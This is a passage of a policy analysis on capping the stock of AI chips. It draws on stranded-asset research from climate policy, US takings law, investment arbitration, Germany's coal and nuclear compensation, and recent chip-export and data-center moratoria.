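Governments can avoid much of the resistance by regulating only new equipment. *Instrument Choice and Stranded Assets in the Transition to Clean Capital* (Rozenberg, Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2017) compares this approach with a carbon price. It uses a Ramsey model, a standard tool for finding the levels of consumption and investment over time that make a society best off. In the model, companies can invest in clean or polluting equipment but cannot convert one into the other.

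An optimal carbon price meets the climate target at the lowest total cost, partly by making some polluting equipment too expensive to run. This strands the equipment and causes its owners a heavy, immediate loss. Phasing the price in gradually can prevent stranding, though the owners' income may still drop when the price takes effect. The alternatives are efficiency standards for new equipment or "feebates", which charge buyers of polluting equipment and pay buyers of clean equipment. These leave existing owners' income intact but cost society more overall.

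The extra cost arises because the worst equipment keeps running. Suppose a country has power plants of evenly spread ages, each lasting 40 years, and wants to cut their emissions by 30% within ten years. Only a quarter of the plants will wear out in that time. Even if every replacement emits nothing, a rule for new plants cuts emissions by only 25%, and the country has to make the remaining cuts elsewhere at higher cost. A carbon price would lead owners to close whichever plants were cheapest to give up, or run them less.

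Sparing existing AI chips would cause a much shorter delay. If chips lasted five years and had evenly spread ages, a ban on new ones would reduce the stock by 40% in two years. The real stock is younger, so the same ban would reduce it by only 15% in three years, but most of the rest would disappear in the following two. A government willing to wait five years could therefore reach almost any cap without switching off a working chip. If it considered the danger urgent, the main drawback of avoiding resistance this way would be the first three or four years of that wait.

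Even a limit on new chips would strand some investment, because companies have committed trillions of dollars to chips and data centers that do not exist yet. Rozenberg and colleagues count only existing equipment, so their analysis leaves out commitments like these.

### Whose assets lose value

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes a struggle between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields and coal plants, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal property and farms in dry regions. Each group wants policies that protect its own assets, and these usually harm the other group's. The paper argues that this struggle explains more about climate policy than the free-rider problem that researchers long mainly focused on, in which each country hopes others will pay to cut emissions.

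Colgan, Green and Hale call this struggle existential when an owner could completely lose something of central importance. A company can compromise over a tariff that lowers its profits, but a coal-mining company may find no version of a plan to end coal acceptable. Owners fight hardest when they have no other use for an asset and cannot sell it without a loss. Selling the asset does not remove the opposition, because the buyer then has the same reason to resist.

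Valuable assets give their owners money for lobbying, and politicians hesitate to damage important industries even when nobody lobbies them. The five largest private oil companies spent more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying, far less than the $1.4 trillion the whole industry could lose. But if a strict policy lasts, polluting assets lose value and their owners lose influence, which makes the policy easier to maintain.

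The theory rests on a broad simplification, and Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that culture and political institutions matter too. Norway has a lot of oil, but attitudes toward climate policy there are relatively favorable. In the Polish coal town of Bełchatów, even residents who don't work in the industry regard coal as part of their way of life.

The theory suggests that some AI companies would resist a cap on AI chips more than others. Chipmakers and heavily indebted neoclouds have the most to lose. Alphabet and Amazon, which could earn scarcity rent, might prefer a cap at today's level to one that let competitors catch up. Colgan and colleagues note that owners of polluting assets sometimes support climate rules that hurt their rivals more.

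Supporters of a cap are harder to identify than opponents. Colgan and colleagues count labor as an asset, so workers whose skills AI could replace might support a cap, as farmers support climate policy. But the worst outcome that its proponents fear, humanity losing control of AI, would harm everyone, including chip owners. People with a small share in a very large and uncertain benefit rarely organize as effectively as companies facing a definite loss. The voters who backed data-center restrictions in November 2026 could organize around a specific local site, which gives them more reason to oppose new construction than to support a limit on chips.

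Green develops the theory in *Existential Politics* (2025), which argues that carbon pricing, offsets and net-zero targets accommodate owners of fossil-fuel assets too much. Green wants governments to use tax, finance and trade rules to weaken those owners and create more owners of clean assets. A government's ability to build a similar coalition for an AI chip cap depends largely on whether the cap would create an industry that benefits from it.

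### How closely AI chips resemble fossil-fuel assets

| Feature | Fossil fuels | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Working life | About 40 years for a power plant | About six years for a chip, longer for its building |
| Age | 49% of fossil-fueled generating capacity was under 15 years old in 2018 | Two thirds of computing power was under one year old in 2025 |
| Growth | Committed emissions rose 9% a year from 2002 to 2014 | Computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year |
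| Ownership | 1,759 companies own 93% of potential oil and gas losses | Five companies own 71% of computing power |
| Government share | 34% of oil and gas losses | Mainly indirect, through taxes and pension funds |
| Substitutes | Wind, solar and nuclear power | No close substitute at the same scale |
| Source of harm | Nearly every use | Certain uses |

Because chips wear out so quickly, research on power plants applies better to data-center buildings and electricity contracts than to the chips themselves. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that a data center can become obsolete before its owner repays the debt if chips change quickly or demand moves elsewhere.

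The comparison also leaves out how the owners raised their money. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* likens data centers to the fiber-optic cables of the early 2000s, which were badly financed but eventually proved useful. After that boom, WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller telecommunications companies failed. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) emphasizes that much of today's AI investment comes from profitable companies with large cash flows. Those cash flows also give the companies more money to oppose a cap.

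Loss estimates go out of date much faster for AI than for climate policy because the AI chip stock is growing so quickly. It doubles in about seven months, whereas committed emissions, growing at 9% a year, took about eight years. Rapid growth also means that most of the investment has yet to be made. Proposed power plants accounted for 22% of the committed emissions that Tong and colleagues counted, while about 74% of Alphabet's $1.2 trillion of assets and commitments in June 2026 was money it had promised but not yet paid. Canceled contracts therefore matter far more for AI than early closures, which have received most of the attention in climate research.

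Ownership of fossil-fuel assets can also be concentrated. Tocco (2026), summarizing a study by Fofrich Navarro and colleagues, reports that 25 owners hold $770 billion of the power plants that climate policy could strand. *Concentration of asset owners exposed to power sector stranded assets* warns that such owners may resist climate policy. The same risk applies to AI, where a handful of companies could easily coordinate their lobbying. But a government would also have fewer companies to inspect and negotiate with, and those companies would disagree if a cap enriched some and ruined others.

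A state that owns oil fields loses income directly when it restricts production, which helps explain why Saudi Arabia has worked against international climate action. The US government does not own AI assets on a similar scale, so it has less financial reason to protect them, although private owners can sue for compensation.

A chip cap would affect other countries in almost the opposite way from climate policy. Climate policy reduces demand for fossil fuels, which lowers their price and benefits importing countries. A chip cap reduces supply, so countries that rent computing power from American companies would pay more. They would support a cap only if they valued the reduction in risk enough to accept higher prices. Countries that export AI hardware would lose too.

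The lack of a substitute is probably the most serious difference. Wind and solar power can replace a closed coal plant and supply households with the same electricity. The replacement takes time, and Burda, Goeth and Zessner-Spitzenberg (2025), in *Capital Adjustment Costs and Stranded Assets in an Optimal Energy Transition*, show that the cost of building quickly limits substitution even between energy sources that are perfect substitutes in the long run. But the wind and solar industries provide jobs, profits and political allies. Semieniuk and colleagues add that growing industries normally help the financial system absorb losses in declining ones.

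A chip cap would create fewer opportunities of this kind. Companies could get more from each chip through better software, but the resulting gains in AI capability would work against the cap's purpose. Some money and workers would move to ordinary computing or other industries, and firms that verify compliance might grow. None of this would replace the computing power customers had lost. Campiglio and colleagues found that stranding is affordable if clean industries grow fast enough, so their finding gives little reassurance about AI.

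Burning a tonne of coal releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide whatever the electricity is for, but a chip can run a medical model one day and help train a dangerous one the next. If inspectors can tell what the chips are doing, a limit on their use can prevent the harm while leaving them in service, which could make a cap unnecessary. Carbon capture could similarly let coal plants keep running with lower emissions, but so far it has been too expensive for most of them.

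## Would governments have to compensate the owners?

American law would probably not require the government to compensate owners for most of the investment a cap would strand. The main exception is an order to hand over the chips, and some foreign owners might also have claims under investment treaties. But governments often pay owners before a court orders it, because payment can end lawsuits and soften opposition.

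### American takings law

The takings clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". The clause covers chips and buildings as well as land. A company that thinks a federal cap has taken its property can sue in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can generally award only money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023). Takings claims would therefore make a cap more expensive but would not block it.

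The government has to pay when it takes possession of property, however good its reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*, the Court applied this rule in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) to raisins that handlers had to give up to the government under a price-support program. A law that made owners surrender AI chips would probably fall under the same rule.

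An order to destroy chips is harder to classify. After a mass shooting in 2017, the government reclassified bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire rapidly, as illegal machine guns. Owners had to destroy them or hand them in. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit denied the owners compensation because a much older law already banned machine guns. The Supreme Court later struck down the reclassification. In June 2026, the Court of Federal Claims allowed a claim over 85,000 bump stocks to proceed, according to the property-law blog inversecondemnation (2026), but the owners have not yet won. Chip owners would have a stronger claim than the owners in *McCutchen* because no earlier law bans AI chips.

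A rule can also be a taking even if the government never touches the property. In 1986 a developer named Lucas bought two beachfront lots in South Carolina, planning to build houses on them, and two years later the state banned building there. A trial court found the lots worthless and awarded Lucas $1.2 million. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economic use of land requires compensation, unless property or nuisance law already forbade the use.

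Chip owners would struggle to rely on *Lucas*. Justice Scalia wrote in that case that owners of personal property, unlike landowners, should expect that a new regulation might make their property worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale. An idle chip also keeps some value if its owner can export it or sell it as a replacement. A worldwide cap with no replacements allowed would come closest to causing a total loss.

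Courts would decide most claims with the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), under which owners seldom win. In that case, New York City had refused to allow a 53-story office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. The Supreme Court considered the economic impact on the owner, the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, partly because the terminal still earned a reasonable return and the owner could transfer its unused building rights to other sites.

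Whether owners are owed compensation can depend on what a court counts as the property. If a hyperscaler has to switch off 10,000 of its million chips, it loses all use of those chips but only 1% of its fleet. In *Penn Central* the owner could not treat the air above the terminal as a separate property, so a court would probably consider at least the whole data center. That would help a neocloud with one idle site more than it would help Amazon.

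### An idle chip, a half-built data center and an unfilled order

If a cap idled chips that had been running lawfully, their owner would have a fairly strong argument for compensation under *Penn Central*, because the loss could be large and the owner had good reason to expect to keep using them. But several precedents favor the government. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the owners were owed nothing, because the government had not occupied or used the mines and only wanted to free workers and equipment for the war. The government did have to pay for a coal mine that it seized and ran to prevent a strike.

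The gold-mine order was a temporary wartime measure, so it would be a weaker precedent for a permanent peacetime cap. *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) may be a closer parallel. It concerned a federal ban on selling eagle feathers and other parts, including those that dealers had acquired legally. The Court found no taking because the dealers could still keep the items or charge people to see them. An idle chip has no comparable use, but its owner could usually still sell it.

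The best precedent for a half-built data center is a nuclear plant in Barnwell, South Carolina. Allied-General Nuclear Services began building it in 1971, with a federal construction permit, to extract reusable uranium and plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The plant was nearly finished in 1977 when President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, because plutonium can also be used in weapons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped considering the operating license. The owners sued for compensation and lost. Yannello put their claim at $500 million in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*. NL Industries, which had built a fleet to carry fuel to Barnwell, also sued and lost. Nichols (1988) called the fleet "elaborate and costly" in *NL Industries, Inc. v. the United States*.

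According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief For The United States In Opposition*, the appeals court reasoned mainly that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and that the owners had always known the commission could refuse a license on security grounds. Officials had encouraged the project but never promised that it could operate.

The safety argument would apply to AI if judges accepted that more chips were dangerous. The argument about notice would be much weaker, since an American data center needs no federal license to operate. If Congress required such a license now, companies that built afterward would have less reason to expect compensation.

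A moratorium would be easier to defend than a permanent ban. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that building bans lasting almost three years around Lake Tahoe were not automatically takings, because a court has to consider the property's whole life. Chips, however, become obsolete much faster than land does. If the price of computing power falls by 33% a year, chips kept in storage for three years lose about 70% of their value, so their owners could argue that even a temporary ban had taken most of that value.

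Unfilled orders would have very little protection. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel plant's entire output, which cost a customer called Omnia its contract to buy steel at a low price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had frustrated the contract without taking it. A year later, the Court ruled that the government did have to pay a company whose contract for a ship it had taken over, and had to credit the installments the company had already paid. A ban on chip sales would resemble the steel case. If the government took over companies' chip orders to stock a public compute reserve, it would probably have to pay.

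A limit on future purchases is much easier to defend than an order to switch off installed chips, because a company does not own chips it has not bought and would know the rules before spending the money. Companies would have no claim for data centers they had only announced, and shareholders would have none for a fall in share prices caused by fear of a future law.

A government promise can give owners a claim to compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide company could claim compensation for trade secrets it gave the government between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not for those it submitted before or after. If Congress guaranteed that existing chips could run until they wore out and later lowered the cap, owners who had relied on the guarantee would have a similar claim.

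### How much a court would award

An owner who wins a compensation claim receives fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The award normally leaves out indirect losses, so a company might get the value of its chips but nothing for the take-or-pay electricity contract it signed to run them. Some change-in-law clauses in private contracts could reduce those losses, but the government would not have to cover the rest.

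The government generally does not have to pay for value that it created, so a court should ignore any rise in chip prices caused by the cap. It is less clear whether a company's scarcity rent, the extra income from its running chips, would reduce its compensation for the idle ones. When the government takes part of a piece of land, a court can subtract any benefit to the rest from the owner's compensation. But in *Horne* the Supreme Court refused to subtract the benefit that growers received from the raisin program. If courts followed *Horne*, a hyperscaler could collect both scarcity rent and full compensation for its idle chips.

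The Takings Clause may not protect utilities' shareholders. In 1989 the Supreme Court allowed Pennsylvania to stop a utility from charging customers for canceled nuclear plants, because the overall effect on the utility was small. A regulator could probably treat the cost of a power line to an unused data center the same way, unless the loss threatened the utility's finances.

### Claims by foreign investors

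Many investment treaties let a foreign company take a government to international arbitration instead of suing in that country's courts. The best-known disputes over stranded assets arose under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments.

In 2019 the Netherlands passed a law to end coal-fired power by 2030. The German energy company RWE began arbitration in February 2021, claiming €1.4 billion, according to SOMO's *Energy giant RWE withdraws billion-euro claim against the Netherlands*. Its competitor Uniper also filed a case, and SOMO puts their combined claims at €2.4 billion. Both companies also sued in Dutch courts. The owners had expected their plants to run for about 40 years, DutchNews.nl (2022) reported, but a court in The Hague found the ban proportionate and refused damages.

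The arbitrators never decided whether the Netherlands owed anything. Uniper withdrew its case after the German government rescued the company. RWE withdrew after Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2023 that EU law barred this kind of claim by an EU company against an EU country. That ruling would not bar a claim by an American or Gulf investor.

Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought a case against Italy for refusing it permission to produce oil from the Ombrina Mare field off the Italian coast. In 2022 the arbitrators awarded it €184 million in damages, about €6.7 million in decommissioning costs, and interest, according to IISD's *ICSID tribunal finds that Italy committed an unlawful expropriation*. The field had never gone into production. American courts, by contrast, awarded nothing for the Barnwell plant, which was nearly finished but had no operating license.

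A review committee annulled the award in June 2025 because one arbitrator had not disclosed an old criminal conviction in Italy and later acquittal, the law firm Cuatrecasas explains. The committee did not decide that Italy had been right. Rockhopper will receive €31 million from its insurance against annulment and has begun a new arbitration, according to IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026).

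In 2022 Tienhaara and colleagues estimated in *Science* that governments could face claims of up to $340 billion for canceling oil and gas projects. That is more than the $321 billion of public climate finance worldwide in fiscal year 2020, according to Boston University's *How Treaty-protected Fossil Fuel Projects Could Delay Climate Action*. Jones Day's *Predicted Rise in Climate-Related Investment Arbitration Claims on the Horizon* (2022) describes the two scenarios behind the estimate. In one, governments cancel only projects whose owners had not made a final decision to invest by the end of 2021. In the other, they also cancel projects whose owners had made that decision.

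The $340 billion measures exposure, and actual awards would be lower because some owners would never sue and others would lose. The figure also leaves out coal, pipelines and liquefied natural gas terminals, according to the researchers' article in The Conversation.

Gulf investors have limited treaty protection in the United States, even though some are spending heavily on data centers there. Abu Dhabi's MGX, for example, joined a group that agreed in 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. The United States has agreements with Bahrain and Oman that allow investors to seek arbitration, but it has none with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait. Investors from Canada, Japan and most of Western Europe also lack this protection. All of these investors can still seek compensation under the takings clause, most simply through an American subsidiary.

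Gulf investments are safer in Europe than in the United States because several European countries have investment treaties with Gulf states. A European government that capped chips could face arbitration even if American courts rejected identical claims. Leaving a treaty may not remove that risk for a long time. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, keeps applying for 20 years after a country leaves (MarketBeat, 2022).

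### What Germany paid

Germany chose to pay for much of its coal exit. In 2021 it asked the European Commission to approve €4.35 billion for its two main producers of lignite power. Lignite is a very polluting coal. RWE was to receive €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion, according to Modern Power Systems. The Commission had to check that the payments were no larger than necessary, because state aid can distort competition.

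LEAG's payment covers the fixed costs of closing early, including support for workers, plus forgone profits that a formula will determine, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. About €1.2 billion is for fixed costs. LEAG will receive up to €550 million more only if its plants would have stayed profitable after their closure dates, as Particle.news' *EU Clears Up to €1.75 Billion in German Aid to Leag* explains. This condition protects taxpayers from paying for plants that the market would have closed anyway.

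Germany's nuclear exit cost less but took longer to settle. In late 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's reactors, but it reversed the decision a few months later, after the Fukushima accident. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the exit was broadly lawful, but that the government owed companies compensation for some of the electricity they could no longer produce under their 2002 allowances and for money they had spent counting on the extension.

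In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies €2.43 billion.

| Company | Payment |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425m |
| RWE | €880m |
| EnBW | €80m |
| E.ON | €42.5m |

Most of the money was for the unused allowances, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour. In return, the companies dropped their legal cases, including an arbitration in which Sweden's Vattenfall had sought more than €4 billion.

Both settlements were slow compared with how quickly AI chips lose value. LEAG signed its final agreement in December 2025 (Linklaters, 2025), more than four years after Germany notified the Commission. The nuclear companies waited ten years. If a cap idled a chip in 2028, the chip would be worth very little by the time its owner was paid on either schedule, so a government would have to record its value at the start.

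### Does compensation encourage the wrong investments?

Sen and von Schickfus (2020), in *Climate policy, stranded assets, and investors expectations*, studied how utility share prices responded as Germany developed an earlier plan to reduce coal power. The government first proposed a levy on old coal plants, then replaced it with payments for closing them. The study found that share prices reacted to neither announcement and fell significantly only when news emerged that EU state-aid rules might prevent the payments.

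Investors could have ignored the levy because they did not expect it to pass, but the later fall in share prices is hard to explain unless they had counted on compensation. AI investors seem less confident that they would be compensated. They sold heavily in November 2026, when limits on data centers became more likely, though much of that fall in prices probably reflected lost growth, for which governments rarely pay.

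Expecting compensation can lead companies to build data centers that a government may soon close. Suppose a data-center hall costs $5 billion. It will bring in $6.5 billion if there is no cap and $1.5 billion if there is one, and the company thinks there is a 40% chance of a cap. Without compensation, the hall would bring in $4.5 billion on average, so the company does not build it. If the government promises to cover any loss, the average rises to $5.9 billion and the company goes ahead. Taxpayers can then expect to pay $1.4 billion for a hall that would have been expected to lose money without the promise.

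Refusing to pay has drawbacks too. A government that bears none of the cost may close assets that were worth keeping, and owners who expect no compensation have more reason to fight closure. RWE accepted Germany's coal exit, which came with compensation, but sued the Netherlands over one that did not. Compensation works best for money that companies spent before they had a clear warning, since reimbursing it cannot encourage them to spend more. The case for compensation is much weaker for money spent after a government has announced a cap, and weaker still for companies that will earn scarcity rent.

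### What full compensation might cost

A rough estimate is possible for a cap that freezes the stock at today's level and lets chips already in use keep running. Alphabet accounts for about 27% of what the largest technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. If it has the same share of their existing assets, multiplying its figures by 3.7 gives the group's totals for installed assets and construction. For the contracted total, the estimate uses the five hyperscalers' $3.2 trillion of commitments.

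The loss rates come from the example of the four halls. The company lost 73% of what it had spent on the half-built hall, and cancelling the contracted hall cost 20% of its planned price.

| Group | Amount | Share lost | Full compensation | Likely duty under US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | $740bn | none | none | none |
| Under construction | $540bn | 73% | $400bn | uncertain, possibly none |
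| Contracted, not started | $3,200bn | 20% | $640bn | probably none |
| Merely announced | unknown | close to none | none | none |

Full compensation would therefore cost about $1 trillion, or 3% of US GDP. This is more than 200 times what Germany set aside for its lignite companies. American taxpayers would not owe all of it, because some of the sites are abroad.

The contracted group is the most uncertain. If leaving those contracts cost 10% of their value, the total would fall to about $700 billion, and at 40% it would rise to $1.7 trillion. The $3.2 trillion also includes electricity and leases for halls that would keep running, which inflates the estimate, but leaving out neoclouds and AI developers lowers it.

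A cap at half of today's stock would add roughly $370 billion in compensation for installed assets, before subtracting their salvage value. The owners of those assets would have the strongest legal claims, so a government that wanted to limit court-ordered compensation would have good reason to let chips that are already running stay in use.

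## What happened when governments limited chips or data centers?

No government has capped its own stock of AI chips, but several have restricted chip exports or stopped new data centers. Most of these limits spared projects already under way, and the most ambitious one never took effect. Investment helped shape the limits, though often because of hopes for future income rather than fear of wasting money already spent.

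### The Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on AI chip exports. It let 18 close allies buy freely, kept China and other arms-embargoed countries cut off, and gave every other country a quota. Mayer Brown (2025) puts the standard quota at 790 million units of "total processing performance", the legal measure of a chip's computing power. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, convert this to 49,901 H100-equivalents per country for 2025 through 2027. One cloud company could use up a country's quota with about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, costing roughly $1 billion.

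The quota had large exceptions. Orders of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents per company per year did not count toward it. Large American cloud companies could apply for trusted status and exceed the quota if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one quota country. A trusted local company could build up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents.

The rule restricted where chips could go without capping how many existed. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that the United States should not move such a critical technology offshore. Patel and colleagues thought total chip shipments might hardly change, because companies would build more in the United States and allied countries instead.

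Developers in Malaysia were building about 3 gigawatts of data-center capacity, and Patel and colleagues described Malaysian capacity as stranded. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so a full quota of H100s would have used only 70 megawatts, or about 2% of the capacity being built. Trusted American companies could have rented some of the rest, but Microsoft's plans for Malaysia already put it close to the 7% limit, and Oracle was far over the limits.

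Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the AI diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. As a result, nobody knows how much of the Malaysian capacity would have stood empty.

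### How far investment explains the withdrawal

Companies had lobbied hard against the rule. Nvidia warned that it would weaken American competitiveness, and Oracle warned that it would hand much of the world market to Chinese suppliers. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published days before the withdrawal, mentions pressure from American companies that wanted to open up foreign markets. But Nvidia mainly stood to lose future sales. The industry was also divided, since Patel and colleagues thought the rule favored Microsoft, Amazon and Google so strongly that it amounted to regulatory capture.

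The Trump administration's treatment of Malaysia is the best evidence that half-built data centers were not the deciding factor in dropping the rule. While the administration was preparing to drop it, it was also considering new controls on Malaysia and Thailand, which had become smuggling hotspots. If it had wanted to rescue stranded data centers, it would have been unlikely to consider restricting Malaysia, which had so many of them.

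Officials had other reasons to drop the rule. India and Israel had complained about being left out of the favored group, and part of the administration wanted to use chips as leverage in deals with individual countries. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day officials announced the withdrawal, and Nvidia agreed that day to supply chips to a Saudi state-owned company. New presidents also often undo their predecessors' last-minute rules. Investment probably contributed to the withdrawal, but officials might well have dropped the rule anyway.

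The Malaysian owners also had little influence in Washington. A cap that idled data centers in Virginia or Texas would hurt companies that employ American workers and lobby American politicians, so sunk costs may be a bigger obstacle to such a cap than they were in this case.

### A federal bill that spares nothing

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* is much harsher toward existing investment. From the day it became law, no construction or upgrading of AI data centers could "commence or proceed", so a company with a half-built data center would have to stop work.

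The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, whatever its size. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts each, even if nobody has shown that they run AI. It is often summarized as a ban on data centers above 20 megawatts, which leaves out the smaller AI sites.

The ban on upgrading also makes the bill stricter than an ordinary construction moratorium. The bill defines a data center to include server racks and other equipment, so putting newer chips into a finished one could be illegal. It does not specify whether an owner may replace a failed chip with an identical one. If such replacements are illegal, the country's AI computing power could only shrink until Congress ended the ban, so the bill would in effect cap the chip stock.

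In the four-hall example, the company would have to stop work on the second hall after spending $3 billion. It might also recover less than under a simple freeze of the stock. Other American owners might not be allowed to install its unused chips, and the bill forbids exporting hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws.

The moratorium has no end date. Congress would first have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and keep data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. It would then have to end the moratorium explicitly. The bill offers owners no compensation while they wait.

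The AI Data Center Moratorium Act is unlikely to pass. Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, 2026, with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Together they make up 10 of the House's 435 members. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will control the next one, but they would need two thirds of each chamber to override a veto from President Trump, who wants data centers built faster. Half-built projects alone cannot explain the bill's lack of support, because it also calls for Congress to regulate AI products and share out the industry's wealth.

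### New York's pause

New York chose a much gentler limit when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the country's first statewide data-center moratorium on July 14, 2026. The order pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but it ends only when the state completes an environmental study, for which the order sets no deadline.

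New York's pause on new hyperscale data centers applies only to projects whose permit applications the state had not yet accepted as complete, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. It does not affect local permits, and it exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. Projects below the size threshold can also proceed, including an expansion by the data-center company DataBank in Orangeburg, as the Rockland County Business Journal reported.

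The order therefore mostly blocks data centers that are still only planned. By May 2026, data centers had requested nearly 12 gigawatts of connections to New York's grid, and more than 8 gigawatts of that had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Developers often request connections for sites they never build, so this figure overstates how much capacity the order stopped.

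One very large project, a 500-megawatt data center, may escape the pause. Stream Data Centers wants to build it at STAMP, an industrial park in rural Genesee County, close to the land of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation. Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers* calls the project an exception to the ban and a test of whether the state can still influence projects already in local permitting.

Stream has sunk little money into the site compared with the planned $19 billion. The fuel-cell company Plug Power agreed to sell Stream land there for $142 million, less than 1% of that total. Ashley (2026), in *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*, reported the day after Hochul's order that Plug Power still expected the sale to go through, with a final deadline in March.

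The local development agency that reviews the project also has a financial stake in it. The agency could earn $76–126 million in fees from Stream, according to Investigative Post's *Genesee IDA has conflict of interest in STAMP data center* (2026). Critics call this a conflict of interest. Expected fees do not guarantee approval, since the agency dropped an earlier version of the project after the Tonawanda Seneca Nation sued over its environmental review.

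Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026) reports that Stream is also seeking $1.43 billion in sales tax exemptions, half from the state and half from local governments. Hochul wants to repeal such exemptions. Without them, Stream's costs would be 7.5% higher, which could affect the project more than a one-year delay would.

New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June. It would pause permits for data centers above 20 megawatts for a year, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) reports that the bill would also require large data centers that are already running to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t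 Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the bill was on its way to Hochul's desk in early December. Her decision will show how much she is willing to require of existing owners.

### One project in Maine

Maine nearly adopted a moratorium before New York did. The legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a $550 million data center planned at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity*. Mills otherwise accepted the case for a pause.

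This is the clearest case of investment defeating a limit, even though the project was still mostly a plan and would cost less than 0.02% of what the five hyperscalers have committed to spend. Mills was protecting jobs and tax revenue that a struggling town hoped for, and a calculation of sunk costs would have left them out almost entirely.

Local support seems to have mattered more than the size of a project's budget. The Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia, which neighbors opposed, would have covered 2,100 acres and cost about $100 billion, nearly 200 times as much as the project in Jay. The plan ended after its developer, QTS, gave up its last appeal in a fight over the site.

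Voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers in June 2026, and Seattle has paused large new ones. The Seattle pause can do little about projects that are well advanced, because Washington state law generally lets developers build under the rules in force when they submitted a complete building-permit application.

### Earlier limits in Singapore and Ireland

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they were using so much of its land and electricity. It did not close any, and companies could finish those they had already started, as Facebook did with a large one during the pause. The government began accepting proposals again in 2022, through a competition that awarded about 80 megawatts of capacity to four operators.

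Owners of existing data centers in Singapore benefited from the pause. Vacant space nearly disappeared, and rents became some of the highest in Asia. A cap on AI chips could also produce this kind of scarcity rent. Developers who could not build in Singapore went across the border to Johor, Malaysia, so the pause helped create the capacity that the Diffusion rule later threatened.

Ireland limited data centers' grid connections rather than their construction. From about 2021, the grid operator EirGrid largely stopped offering new connections to data centers around Dublin, where the network was under strain, but it honored the contracts it had already signed. Data centers' electricity use kept growing under this limit, rising from 14% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021 to 22% in 2024.

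In late 2025, Ireland's energy regulator decided to allow new grid connections for data centers that bring enough of their own generation or storage. Companies had kept asking to build in Dublin while the limit was in place, but the regulator eased it only once it had found a way to protect the grid.

| Limit | What it stops | Projects under way |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Would have to stop |
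| New York's order | State permits for 50 megawatts or more | Continue if the application was complete |
| Maine's bill | New large data centers | Unaffected, because of the veto |
| Singapore, 2019–2022 | New data centers | Companies finished them |
| Ireland, from 2021 | New grid connections around Dublin | Kept their contracts |

Every limit in the table that took effect exempted existing projects. That kept financial losses small, but it also meant that none of these governments learned what happens when owners must abandon a half-built site.

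### What the 38 "stranded" gigawatts are

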